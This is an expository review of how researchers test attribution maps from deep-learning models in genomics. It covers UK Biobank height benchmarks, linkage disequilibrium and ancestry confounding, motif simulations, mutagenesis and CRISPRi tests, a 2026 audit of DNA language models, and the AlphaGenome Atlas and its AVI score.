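In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) tested attribution methods on networks that predict height. They used more than half a million variants from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, and first removed the effects of age and sex on height. They compared saliency (the size of the gradient), DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, which estimates integrated gradients by random sampling. To rank the variants, they averaged the absolute scores over about 33,000 people kept out of training.

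They measured three things:

- Recall is the share of planted variants that appear among the top-ranked ones. The team added 400 artificial variants associated with height: 100 additive, 100 dominant (one copy has the same effect as two), 100 recessive (only two copies have an effect) and 50 pairs that matter only in combination.
- Precision is estimated with decoys. The team shuffled the real genotypes among people, which breaks any link with height, and trained a network on the real and shuffled variants together. Precision is 1 minus the number of decoys in the top group divided by the number of real variants there.
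- Stability is how little a variant's score varies among ten networks trained from different random starts. The team divided the standard deviation of the ten scores by their mean, so lower values are better.

They also ran each method with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting scores. The table shows recall and precision for the top 1% of variants, and the median variation between networks.

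| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs | Precision | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

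DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP scored almost the same as integrated gradients. Saliency, the simplest method, had the best combined score, 0.66. The other three reached 0.64 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 without it.

The baseline probably explains much of this pattern. It set each variant to its most common genotype, which 86–90% of people have at the planted dominant variants. For these people, the input equals the baseline there and integrated gradients gives exactly zero, which lowers the average. Saliency avoids this because it doesn't compare the input with a baseline. SmoothGrad adds noise that moves nearly every input away from the baseline, so it may have helped more by undoing this effect than by removing noise.

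Both rankings are valid. Saliency measures how strongly the prediction would respond to a change in the number of copies of a variant, while averaged integrated gradients measure how much the variant moved predictions in this group of people. A rare variant with a large effect can therefore rank high by saliency and low by averaged integrated gradients.

The ordinary association test also achieved perfect recall for additive variants, which makes that result less impressive. The weakest planted correlation with height was meant to be 0.018, which is about nine standard errors from zero in a training set of roughly 260,000 people. The 20% recall for interacting pairs is more interesting, because the association test found none of them.

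The benchmark can't show whether attribution finds causal variants. Reynolds and Pan generated each planted variant from people's heights plus random noise, so it had no correlated neighbours that could receive part of its attribution, and they list the missing linkage disequilibrium as a limitation. The precision estimate also doesn't distinguish causal variants from their non-causal neighbours. For saliency, a precision of 0.92 means the top group contains about 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys. But a non-causal variant next to a causal one is also associated with height, so it outranks the decoys and counts as a success.

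### Planted variants with real neighbours

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, kept the correlations between variants by combining real human chromosomes into simulated people. They chose 30 variants as causal and generated the disease from those. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.018 for a random one.

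Integrated gradients scored 0.61 with 2,000 people when the effects were additive. The score fell to 0.31 when the effects included dominance and interactions, and with 200 people it was 0.11.

The team attributes part of the problem to the straight line from baseline to input, which passes through combinations of variants that nobody in the study has. Their alternative moves in steps through participants' genotypes. When variants had non-additive effects, it scored 0.57 with 2,000 people and 0.19 with 200. Some of the apparent errors were credit given to variants strongly correlated with a causal one (r² above 0.8), and counting those variants as correct raised the 0.57 to 0.71.

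Niwarthana and colleagues' real data, on Parkinson's disease, came from only 217 people, so they treat the ranking of individual variants in that data as weak evidence.

Another approach is to remove the neighbours before training. Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, kept one leading variant from each correlated block. DeepLIFT then gave high scores to variants near two well-established genes, *TCF7L2* for type 2 diabetes and *PITX2* for atrial fibrillation. Removing neighbours makes the rankings tidier, but each remaining variant represents its whole block, and Zhu and colleagues state that the scores aren't evidence of causality.

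Data from other populations can help narrow down the causal variant, because variants that are inherited together in one population may not be in another. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) recommends such comparisons.

### Interactions that aren't there

Linkage disequilibrium can also create false interactions. Suppose a causal letter c is missing from the data and occurs only on chromosomes that carry both a and b. Risk then rises only where a and b occur together. A network would learn their product, and a faithful explanation would show an interaction between a and b, although c acts alone.

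Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this by simulating traits with purely additive effects and then deleting some of the causal variants. Networks that could represent interactions still beat linear ones by 1.6%. When the team multiplied each input by a weight that already accounted for linkage disequilibrium, the advantage fell to a non-significant 0.2%.

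With the same weighting, the nonlinear networks had a median advantage of 6.9% over linear ones on 28 real traits in UK Biobank, so some real interactions may exist. But the nonlinear networks performed only 93.2% as well as published additive scores.

Other groups report that networks outperform additive models. Zhu and colleagues found this for eight diseases, and Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues found it for inflammatory bowel disease in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023). *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports an improvement over the lasso for type 1 diabetes. The disagreement may come partly from which additive models were used for comparison, since Kelemen and colleagues used scores from large outside studies. Where an additive score predicts as well as a network, it is the better choice for explanation because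 each variant's contribution can be read directly, without an attribution method.

### A schizophrenia network built from gene annotations

van Hilten, Kushner and colleagues (2021), in *GenNet framework*, designed a network whose structure provides the explanation. Each variant connects only to the gene it is annotated to, and each gene connects to the output. The weight between a gene and the output then serves as the gene's importance.

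They trained it on 1,288,701 variants from the protein-coding DNA of 4,969 Swedish people with schizophrenia and 6,245 without it. Its best AUROC over ten runs was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a lasso model. The genes with the largest weights were *ZNF773*, *PCNT* and *DYSF*. Earlier studies had found only weak evidence linking *PCNT* to schizophrenia, though its protein interacts with that of *DISC1*, a gene long suspected of a role in the disease.

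The team then built networks with the same number of connections, but assigned at random. For schizophrenia, the random networks predicted significantly better, so the annotated network's accuracy is no evidence that its genes are the right ones. For eye colour, where a few genes have large effects, the annotated network predicted better.

Hair and eye colour also show how the labels can mislead. The network for red hair detected the well-known gene *MC1R* even though the annotations didn't include it, because variants assigned to other genes were in linkage disequilibrium with it. For eye colour, *HERC2* ranked high, but it contains an enhancer that controls the neighbouring pigment gene *OCA2*. A network that connects variants to genes by their position can't represent this regulation.

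### Confounding by ancestry

A variant can be important to a risk model without being near anything causal. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* retells the classic example of a genetic study of chopstick use. Suppose half the participants come from a population where everyone uses chopsticks and a certain DNA letter has a frequency of 80%, and the other half from one where nobody does and the frequency is 20%. Across the whole study, the number of copies of that letter correlates with chopstick use at 0.73, although it has no effect on how anyone eats. A model would give the variant a large weight, and a faithful attribution method would rank it highly.

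The usual remedy is to include principal components, which summarise the main patterns of genetic variation among participants and often track ancestry, but they don't always suffice. For example, earlier studies had reported that natural selection caused differences in height scores between European populations. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* and *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* tested this again with the more uniform UK Biobank data and found that much of the evidence for selection came from uncorrected ancestry differences.

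Reynolds and Pan limited their study of height to people who identified as white British, which reduces the problem, but they didn't adjust for principal components. Their decoys can't detect the remaining confounding by ancestry, because shuffling genotypes among people removes the link with ancestry as well as the link with height. A real variant that only tracks ancestry would therefore still outrank its decoy. Networks can learn ancestry from such data. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* trains them to do so, and uses the same four attribution methods to find the variants they rely on.

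Comparing siblings is a stronger check, because full siblings have the same ancestry and mostly the same upbringing. Kelly and colleagues took pairs in which only one person had a disease and counted how often that person had the higher score, which would happen in 50% of pairs by chance. For coronary artery disease, it happened in 57.3% of unrelated pairs and 53.8% of sibling pairs, a loss of 48% of the accuracy above chance. Adjusting for 16 principal components reduced the loss to 36%. For educational attainment, which the team included as a trait known to be heavily confounded, the loss was 64% before adjustment and 60% after. Across all traits, the adjustment made no significant difference to the loss.

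Confounding explains only part of the loss. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores differ less than those of unrelated people. Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home environment. For example, a variant that makes parents more likely to smoke can raise the child's chance of smoking even if the child doesn't inherit it. In a study of unrelated people, the variant's estimated effect would include some of the effect of the parents' smoking.

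Kelly and colleagues tested only additive scores. They warn that neural networks could exploit more complex patterns of confounding, which linear corrections such as principal components can't remove.

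## From 2021: testing the maps against known biology

Researchers can rarely check whether a variant that a risk model highlights affects the disease, but they can check importance maps of regulatory DNA more easily. They can plant motifs in simulated sequences and see whether a map highlights them, or compare a map with known binding sites and the measured effects of mutations or of silencing enhancers. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another, because the tests use different definitions of a correct answer.

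### Simulated sequences

Only in a simulation does the researcher know where every motif is. The early simulations planted a few motifs at random places in random letters. In 2021, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, built harder ones from regions that are accessible in five human cell lines:

1. They ran a motif finder on the accessible regions, each 400 letters long, and recorded every match. They also recorded matches to the same motifs in regions that are accessible only in other cell types.
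2. They shuffled each accessible sequence, which destroyed any motifs that the finder had missed, and put the recorded matches back in their original positions.
3. For the inactive class, they put the other regions' matches into shuffled copies of accessible sequences, so that both classes had the same GC content.

The motifs keep their natural partners and positions, and the inactive sequences also contain motifs, so a network can't succeed by detecting a single pattern. The team trained two network designs on each cell line and compared 19 versions of six attribution methods. A method scored well if the letters inside motifs ranked above the others in absolute importance.

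DeepLIFT usually did best and in silico mutagenesis (ISM) second best. GradCAM, a method from image recognition, did poorly, although a version of it had done well on a simple simulation with one planted motif. It gives each filter the same weight along the whole sequence, so it can't represent a motif whose effect depends on its position or neighbours. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input. The network's output sometimes moved away from its final value along the straight line from baseline to sequence, which supports the earlier worry about intermediate points that aren't real DNA.

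For DeepLIFT, the baseline mattered more than the choice between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules. Shuffled sequences consistently worked better as baselines than an all-zeros table or average letter frequencies, and the benefit of adding shuffles levelled off after 20. The best maps came from the more accurate of the two designs, but the 390 networks described earlier show that more accurate networks don't always produce better maps.

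Two of the three researchers had developed DeepLIFT, and some of the test conditions may have favoured it. For each cell line, they scored the 10,000 sequences that one of the networks most confidently predicted to be accessible. These are the most likely to contain redundant motifs, which ISM misses. Prakash and colleagues give two possible reasons for ISM's lower score. One is saturation, and the other is that they used a motif finder to define the correct answers. Some of the planted matches may have no effect in their surroundings, in which case ISM's low scores for them would be correct.

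This second explanation applies to simulations in general, because knowing where a motif is doesn't tell us whether the network uses it. The networks here reached AUROCs of only 0.77 to 0.85, so they had probably missed some of the rules. A faithful map would give little weight to a motif the network hadn't learned, and the test would count that as an error.

*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) presents software that makes such tests easier to build. Users can set the spacing of planted motifs and how often they occur together, or mask and move motifs in real sequences. In one demonstration, a conventional motif finder reliably recovered long motifs with high information content but often missed short or variable ones. The same approach could show at what point an attribution method starts to miss a motif, but Ferenc and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, not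 as a benchmark.

### Mutations that flip a prediction

Faithfulness can also be tested by mutating real sequences. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used a network that recognises where cells start translating a gene into protein. They took 1,195 real start sites that the network classified correctly and made every possible single-letter change outside the start signal, 600 per site. Of the 717,000 mutants, 18,682 flipped the prediction. They computed maps of these mutants with seven methods and checked whether the highest-scoring letter fell in the mutated codon, the group of three letters that specifies one building block of the protein. For mutations in the short pattern around the start signal, any letter of that pattern counted.

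The best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, found 45.1% of the mutations. Integrated gradients found 44.3%, DeepLIFT 41.9% and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, 7.0%. The best method found 97.9% of the mutations that created a premature stop codon, which ends the protein early, but no method found more than 3.6% of the other mutations after the start site. Picking a letter at random would have found the right codon about 1.5% of the time.

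Ozbulak and colleagues don't settle why the figures are low, but the design of the test is probably part of the reason. The maps describe the mutated sequences, so a new stop codon can receive a high score, whereas a mutation that weakens a useful pattern may leave little to highlight. A mutation with a tiny effect can also flip a borderline prediction, in which case the highest score should be elsewhere. The low figures are therefore not good evidence that the maps are unfaithful, but they do show that a reader can't rely on the tallest letter in a patient's sequence to find a harmful mutation.

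### Measured effects of mutations

In saturation mutagenesis, researchers make every possible single-letter change to a regulatory element and measure the effect of each, usually in a reporter assay. In 2019, Kircher and colleagues published such measurements for 20 promoters and enhancers linked to disease, covering more than 30,000 substitutions and deletions. Part of their data became the CAGI5 prediction challenge, which developers still use to test new models.

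These experiments directly test an ISM map, because ISM is the same experiment done on a computer. If the model predicts each mutation's effect correctly, its ISM map is correct by definition, at least for that assay. Other maps are harder to compare with the data. If a sequence has two redundant copies of a motif, mutating either one alone would have no effect in the assay, as ISM predicts, but DeepLIFT gives each copy half the credit. The measurement doesn't refute DeepLIFT's scores, because the two copies together do account for the activity. Confirming the scores would require double mutants, and Nagai and colleagues note that saturation mutagenesis gives little insight into how motifs work together.

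In a post on the research blog Genomics × AI (2026), Murphy, Durán and Koo report the best results so far on CAGI5 and on two types of reporter assay. They used only the first part of AlphaGenome, the convolutional layers that recognise local patterns, and adapted it to sequences of 100 to 300 letters. Predictions then took about 500 times less compute. It makes sense that such a small part of the model is enough, because a reporter assay removes the distant DNA that the rest of the model is designed to interpret.

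Poor agreement with a reporter assay is harder to interpret. A model trained on accessibility may disagree with the assay because the model is wrong, or because accessibility experiments and reporter assays differ in noise, bias and range, as Nagai and colleagues point out. Most reporter assays also can't show whether a mutation matters at its normal position in the genome.

### Silenced enhancers

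CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) tests a regulatory element in its normal place in the genome. Researchers fuse a repressor to a form of the protein Cas9 that can't cut DNA, guide it to a suspected enhancer, and measure whether a nearby gene becomes less active. An attribution map passes the test if it assigns high importance to the elements whose silencing lowers the gene's expression.

True enhancer–gene pairs are rare in such data. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* combines experiments in a leukaemia cell line, in which 471 of 10,356 tested pairs were positive. A random ranking would have a precision of 4.5%. The paper uses these data and fine-mapped genetic variants to compare its own model, ENCODE-rE2G, with 616 others.

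Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on CRISPRi data from the same project. It identified true enhancer-gene pairs better than Borzoi did, especially when the enhancer was more than 10,000 letters from the start of the gene. Its area under the precision-recall curve was within 1% of that of the extended ENCODE-rE2G model, although only the latter had been trained on this task. Both AlphaGenome and Borzoi still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers. Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026), in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, list rigorous evaluation against distant perturbations as one of the model's open problems.

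If a map of a gene's predicted expression is flat around a distant enhancer, the enhancer may still matter. A negative CRISPRi result doesn't prove that the map is wrong either, because a second enhancer can make up for the silenced one. Because CRISPRi silences hundreds of letters at once, it can confirm that a map highlights the right element but not the right letters within it.

### The 2026 audit: how papers check their maps

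Most published maps have been through none of these tests. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mention both interpretable machine learning and genomics. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each paper and record its methods and how it checked the results.

In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the maps made sense, and 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the interpretation. Most showed one to three successful examples, usually without stating how many others the researchers had looked at or whether any had failed.

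These figures cover a much wider field than regulatory DNA. The search terms included "protein", "RNA" and "proteomics", and the sample papers given to the language model as instruction include one on protein function and one on the shape of RNA molecules. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time on average. Agreement on the type of validation was 96%, or about four disagreements. Only about three papers in a sample of that size would be expected to contain laboratory tests, so the 2.81% could be off by a fair amount. The 86% is more reliable, because the researcher and the language model agreed on the number of methods in all 100 papers.

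### The audit's experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much these habits matter. They adapted three DNA foundation models (large networks pretrained on DNA), DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to classify sequences as bound or not bound by a transcription factor. The bound sequences were ChIP-seq peaks for five factors. They trained the models on about 289,000 sequences and held out chromosome 9 for testing.

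They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME alters a sequence at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter affects the letters the model predicts at other positions, and the team averaged these effects to get one score per letter.

They chose factors that were easy or difficult in particular ways. For the last column of the table, they took the motif-length stretch of each map with the highest total score and measured how much of the site recorded in the UniBind database it covered. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The third column gives the share of all sequences for that factor, including the unbound ones, that have a recorded site.

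| Factor | Why they chose it | Share with a recorded site | NTv3 accuracy | Overlap with the site (NTv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Strong motif, should be easy | 41% | 0.950 | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Strong motif, should be easy | 26% | 0.885 | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 35% | 0.941 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4, near 0 for the Categorical Jacobian |
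| SP1 | Binds GC-rich DNA | 11% | 0.872 | Near 0 for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds AT-rich DNA | 5% | 0.853 | Near 0 for most sequences |

A 10-letter window placed at random in a 200-letter sequence would overlap a 10-letter site only about 10% of the time. The CTCF maps are clearly much better than that, and the MAX and GATA1 maps probably are too. For SP1 and TBP, the highest peak is nearly useless for locating the recorded site. A paper could still show a convincing picture for these two factors, since a few sequences match well.

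The methods also disagreed with one another. The team ranked all positions by absolute score and computed the rank correlation between each pair of methods. The average correlation ranged from −0.021, between integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, between ISM and LIME. The team also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions, dividing the number of positions on both methods' lists by the number on at least one list. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest overlap, 0.494.

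The pattern resembles the conflicting maps of five simulated sequences in the ARGMINN paper, but on a far larger scale. *A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models* covers 369 ATAC-seq datasets and also concluded that no single interpretation method is best in every situation.

### Deletion and insertion tests

To check faithfulness, the team masked letters from most to least important and recorded the predicted probability of binding after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly. They also started from a fully masked sequence and restored the letters in the same order, where a faithful ranking should make the prediction rise quickly. The area under each curve is the average prediction over all the steps, so a low value is better for masking (deletion) and a high value is better for restoring (insertion).

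For CTCF on NTv3, masking letters in order of their ISM scores lowered the prediction fastest, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian were slowest. Most of the difference appeared within the first 20 to 50 letters masked, about the length of one or two motifs. Across the five factors, integrated gradients usually had the best areas, though they varied a lot between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, every method had a deletion area close to 1, and insertion results were also much worse for SP1 than for the other factors.

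ISM did well for CTCF but may not do as well elsewhere. CTCF binding often depends on a single long site, where changing one letter is enough to weaken the prediction. In an enhancer with redundant motifs, ISM may rank the motifs behind letters that hardly matter. It would then fail the deletion test, even though it correctly describes each single change, because a map scores well on that test by identifying which letters matter together.

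### How far the audit reaches

The measures of agreement are harsher than they look. Most letters in a sequence contribute almost nothing, so their order is close to random, but they still dominate a rank correlation over all positions. Suppose two maps of a 500-letter sequence agree perfectly on the 20 most important letters and rank the other 480 at random. If p is the share of important letters, the rank correlation is roughly

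3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.12.

A correlation of 0.373 is therefore compatible with good agreement about the motif. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also typically shared about two thirds of their top 20 positions. Zhou and colleagues interpret the value of 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, but it is the number of shared positions divided by the number of distinct positions across both lists. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 distinct positions, and 13/27 is 0.48.

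In other ways the comparison may be too lenient. Taking absolute values hides disagreement about direction, so two maps could match perfectly even if one showed a letter raising the prediction and the other showed it lowering the prediction. Some disagreement can also arise without any flaw in the methods, because the Categorical Jacobian describes how the model predicts letters from other letters, not why it classified the sequence as bound.

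Masking is also a problem because the team replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base, and a sequence made mostly of Ns is unlike anything in the genome. A deletion area close to 1 means that the model still predicted binding almost with certainty after most of the sequence was masked, so no ranking of the letters could score well on it. The insertion result for SP1 is a little more informative, because restoring the supposedly important letters didn't quickly restore the prediction. The maps may have picked the wrong letters, or the model may respond to GC content along the whole sequence, in which case no short list of letters would be enough. Replacing letters with random DNA and averaging over many replacements would avoid the Ns.

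The choice of models also affects the results. DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7% of the MAX sequences correctly, so there was little for a map to explain. It also reads DNA in chunks of several letters, which makes scores for single letters less precise. DNA language models in general tend to do worse on regulatory DNA than sequence-to-function models. But weak models alone can't explain the near-total failure on SP1 and TBP, because NTv3 classified more than 85% of those sequences correctly.

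### What counts as the right site

Zhou and colleagues treat the UniBind sites as experimentally validated, but their exact coordinates come partly from computation. UniBind scans ChIP-seq peaks with a matrix for the factor and keeps strong matches near the centre of each peak. The experiment shows that the protein was somewhere in the region, and the matrix match determines the exact position. UniBind therefore misses weak sites that don't fit the matrix and may include good matches that occur by chance.

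The peaks also contain other proteins' motifs. GATA1 often binds next to TAL1, so the TAL1 motif can help a model predict GATA1 binding. If that motif has the highest score in a sequence, the audit counts the map as wrong, even if the GATA1 site scores almost as high. Because the audit uses only the highest-scoring window, it also counts the map as wrong when a region has two sites for the factor, the database lists one, and the other scores highest.

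This probably explains much of the result for TBP. TBP is part of the general machinery that starts transcription, and cells bring it to many promoters that lack its preferred TATA pattern. Its peaks are therefore mostly promoters, which a classifier can recognise by their GC content or by other factors' motifs. The third column of the table fits this explanation. If about half of the sequences are peaks, only about a tenth of the TBP peaks and a quarter of the SP1 peaks contain a recorded site. A network trained on these peaks has to rely mainly on other features, and it may still do so in the few peaks that have a site.

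The unbound sequences make this shortcut easier because the team matched them to the peaks by chromosome and length, but not by GC content or accessibility. Prakash and colleagues removed the GC difference from their simulations because it can confuse the interpretation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition confounds the explanations, but the models themselves may rely on background composition, in which case a faithful map should show it.

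MAX is a harder case than supposed, because the core of its motif, CACGTG, is only six letters long. It isn't surprising, then, that the maps did about as well on MAX as on GATA1.

### Why base-resolution models do better

Attribution maps from models that predict binding at each base have passed harder tests. BPNet's motif sites located footprints better than those from conventional programs, and its predictions held up when the BPNet team edited motifs in living cells. According to Nagai and colleagues, models trained on profiles also learn motifs whose sequence preferences agree with biophysical measurements of binding strength.

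The training data explain part of the difference. A footprint shows where in a region the protein sits, whereas a label of bound or not bound applies to the whole sequence, so a model can learn to predict it from any feature that peaks share. BPNet's advantage over conventional programs depended on training with profiles.

The audit is also a harder test, because it takes one window from every sequence, however flat or noisy the map is, whereas the BPNet team's filters for score and motif match allowed them to leave a sequence without an answer. A fair comparison would run the audit's tests on BPNet or ChromBPNet, with ChIP-nexus footprints as the correct answer. Until someone does this, the audit is strong evidence against reading binding sites off the tallest peak in a fine-tuned DNA language model's attribution map, but much weaker evidence about base-resolution models.

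### Interpreting a peak with no known site

A high peak outside any recorded site can have three causes. The method may have highlighted letters that the model doesn't use, the model may use letters that don't matter in the cell, or the database may lack a real site. An experiment on the computer and another in the laboratory can distinguish these causes.

| Replacing the letters changes the prediction | Replacing them in cells changes the measurement | Most likely explanation |
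|---|---|---|
| No | No | Error of the attribution method |
| Yes | No | Error of the model |
| Yes | Yes | Real site that the database lacks |
| No | Yes | Real site, but the map is not faithful to the model |

The computer experiment comes first because it requires almost no resources. Researchers replace the highlighted stretch with many random sequences and compare the average change in the model's prediction with the effect of replacing other stretches of the same length. If the prediction doesn't change, a second copy of the motif may be compensating, so researchers should also replace similar stretches together before concluding that the attribution method is wrong.

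If the prediction does change, the map has correctly identified letters the model uses, but the model may still be wrong about the cell. Some ways to check this need no new experiments. The letters may match another factor's motif, and existing ChIP-seq data may show that factor bound there. A peak in the map that disappears when the network is retrained from a different random start is probably an accident of training. A peak that persists could still come from a bias that all the networks learned, such as Tn5's sequence preference.

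Only an experiment that changes the DNA letters can settle whether they affect the measurement. Even then, finding no change is weaker evidence than finding a clear one, because the cell may have a second copy of the sequence that compensates.

### The audit's recommendations

Zhou and colleagues sort their guidelines by effort and intend the easiest as a minimum for every paper. Under these, researchers should apply at least three methods of different kinds, report how well the methods agree, and compare the maps with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences. They should also decide how to measure success before looking at the results, report that measure for all test sequences, and explain how they chose any examples.

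The middle tier, which requires more computation, includes deletion tests compared with random masking, and tests that keep only the highest-scoring letters to see whether the prediction holds. Researchers should also repeat the evaluation for confident and uncertain predictions, for GC-rich and AT-rich sequences, and for promoters and enhancers. The audit compares its five methods only with each other in these tests. A random ranking would have shown whether the deletion areas near 1 for SP1 and TBP came from the maps or from the models' response to N.

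The most demanding guidelines are for laboratory work. Under these, researchers should pick targets at random from the whole range of scores, not just the top, and include known functional sites that the map missed. They should also register the targets in advance and publish every result, including failures.

Under the suggested workflow, researchers stop if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance. Stopping is sensible when they do no better than chance, but stopping because they disagree would sometimes throw away useful information. For example, a disagreement between ISM and DeepLIFT can reveal redundant motifs. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right either, because they all share the model's errors.

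### Objections to stricter testing

Zhou and colleagues answer five arguments that such testing is unnecessary, including appeals to a method's theoretical guarantees and to a model's accuracy. The guarantees of methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP don't extend to biology, as the earlier discussion of the axioms explained. An accurate model may not have learned real biology, because GC content can predict binding without causing it.

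Some biologists prefer to judge maps by eye, which can help them notice an unexpected motif. But people remember the maps that fit their expectations and explain away the rest, and a peak a few letters from the true site looks correct in a picture. General machine-learning benchmarks don't replace tests on DNA, since a method that finds the right part of a photograph may still miss a six-letter motif in a long sequence.

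The strongest alternative is laboratory experiments. Zhou and colleagues object that these are expensive and that researchers usually test only their most confident predictions, so nobody learns how often the others fail. BPNet's editing test, for instance, covered only one region, so it doesn't show how many of the model's 241,005 motif sites would pass. Researchers could estimate the error rate by editing a random sample of those sites.

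## 2026: scores for every possible single-letter change

BPNet's motif sites came from selected regions of the mouse genome. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released a database of predictions for the whole human genome, introduced in its *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). The team used in silico mutagenesis (ISM) on a scale nobody had tried before, scoring every possible single-letter change to the reference genome with AlphaGenome, about 9 billion variants in total. They also scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions from population databases (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*).

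Each variant has about 27,000 predictions on average, covering hundreds of human and mouse tissues and cell types. About 15,000 of these estimate the size of the variant's effect, and the rest estimate how active the region is with either allele. The database holds about 240 trillion predictions and takes up a petabyte. At one second per variant, a single processor would have needed 285 years to compute them. Biologists can now look up a variant in a browser instead of running the model.

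The Atlas has the usual limits of ISM, such as low scores for redundant copies of a motif. It also has no scores for pairs of substitutions, such as the pair that creates a CAAT box in the *PIK3R3* promoter. The insertions that activate *TAL1* in leukaemia arise in tumours, so population databases are unlikely to contain them.

### A genome-wide collection of motifs

The Atlas also lists more than 2,500 recurrent motifs and their locations. According to *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), Agentpedia's guide to the database, the team built the motifs from contribution scores calculated from the same ISM results. TF-MoDISco works on the same principle. Humans have only about 1,600 transcription factors, so the list must include several versions of some motifs, or patterns that no transcription factor binds. ISM can miss a motif where a second copy compensates, but this does less harm here than in a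 single map because the motif will still show up where it stands alone. The list of its locations will have gaps, however.

AlphaGenome predicts many kinds of measurement, so a motif can have a separate score for each. A motif whose letters affect predicted accessibility but not expression is probably bound by a factor that opens DNA without switching genes on. Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert, who helped develop BPNet and took part in the Atlas project, sorted transcription factors this way. They identified repressors that leave DNA accessible but keep a gene from switching on.

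The Atlas team (Cheng, Taylor, Nicolaisen and colleagues) tested some motif locations in the laboratory. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics site that analysed their paper, they ran ChIP-nexus experiments on three transcription factors and saw binding footprints at the predicted sites, including differences between cell types. ChIP-nexus locates binding more precisely than ordinary ChIP-seq, so this is better evidence than an overlap with ChIP-seq peaks. But it covers only three factors, and a footprint shows that a protein binds, not that it activates or represses a gene. Zeitlinger told Kahn that four decades of experiments have validated only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. Such a map is therefore useful, but its locations are not yet established.

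### One number from 18 inputs

Nobody can read 27,000 predictions for each of a patient's variants. The team therefore trained a second, much smaller model, which combines a summary of them with other evidence into one number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. It has 18 inputs:

| Inputs | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome predictions | 10 | Accessibility (DNase-seq and ATAC-seq), transcription factor binding, histone marks, start of transcription (two assays), RNA level, splicing, the end of the RNA, DNA contacts |
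| AlphaMissense | 1 | Harm from changing one building block of a protein |
| Protein-disruption labels | 3 | Premature stop or shifted reading frame, lost start, lost stop |
| Conservation | 2 | How little the position has changed in evolution |
| Insertion and deletion labels | 2 | The type of variant |

AlphaMissense is an earlier Google DeepMind model. The first 16 inputs in the table form a list x, and the last two form a list v. As Switzerland Omics explains, the raw score is

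z = w(x, v) · x + b(x, v) + w₀ · x + b₀ + o(v).

The weights w₀ are the same for every variant. A small neural network computes the other weights, w(x, v), separately for each variant, so a splicing prediction can count for more at a conserved position than elsewhere. The terms b(x, v) and b₀ are added to the sums, and o(v) adjusts for insertions and deletions. The published score is the average of six such models.

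The team trained AVI on variants labelled by their frequency in gnomAD, a large database of human genetic variation, rather than on variants that doctors had labelled as harmful or harmless. They used frequency because natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. For each variant, they took a cautious estimate of its frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. Variants below 0.1% counted as "impactful", and those above as "neutral". They then matched the two classes by the letter change and its two neighbouring letters. Without this step, the model could have learned which changes mutation produces most often.

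These labels are crude, since most rare variants are rare because they are recent, not because they are harmful. Suppose 5% of the "impactful" class are harmful and the rest are no different from the "neutral" class. With equal numbers in both classes, a perfect detector of harm would classify only 52.5% of variants correctly. Ranking the harmful variants first would still be the best way to predict rarity, so training on these labels can produce a useful ranking.

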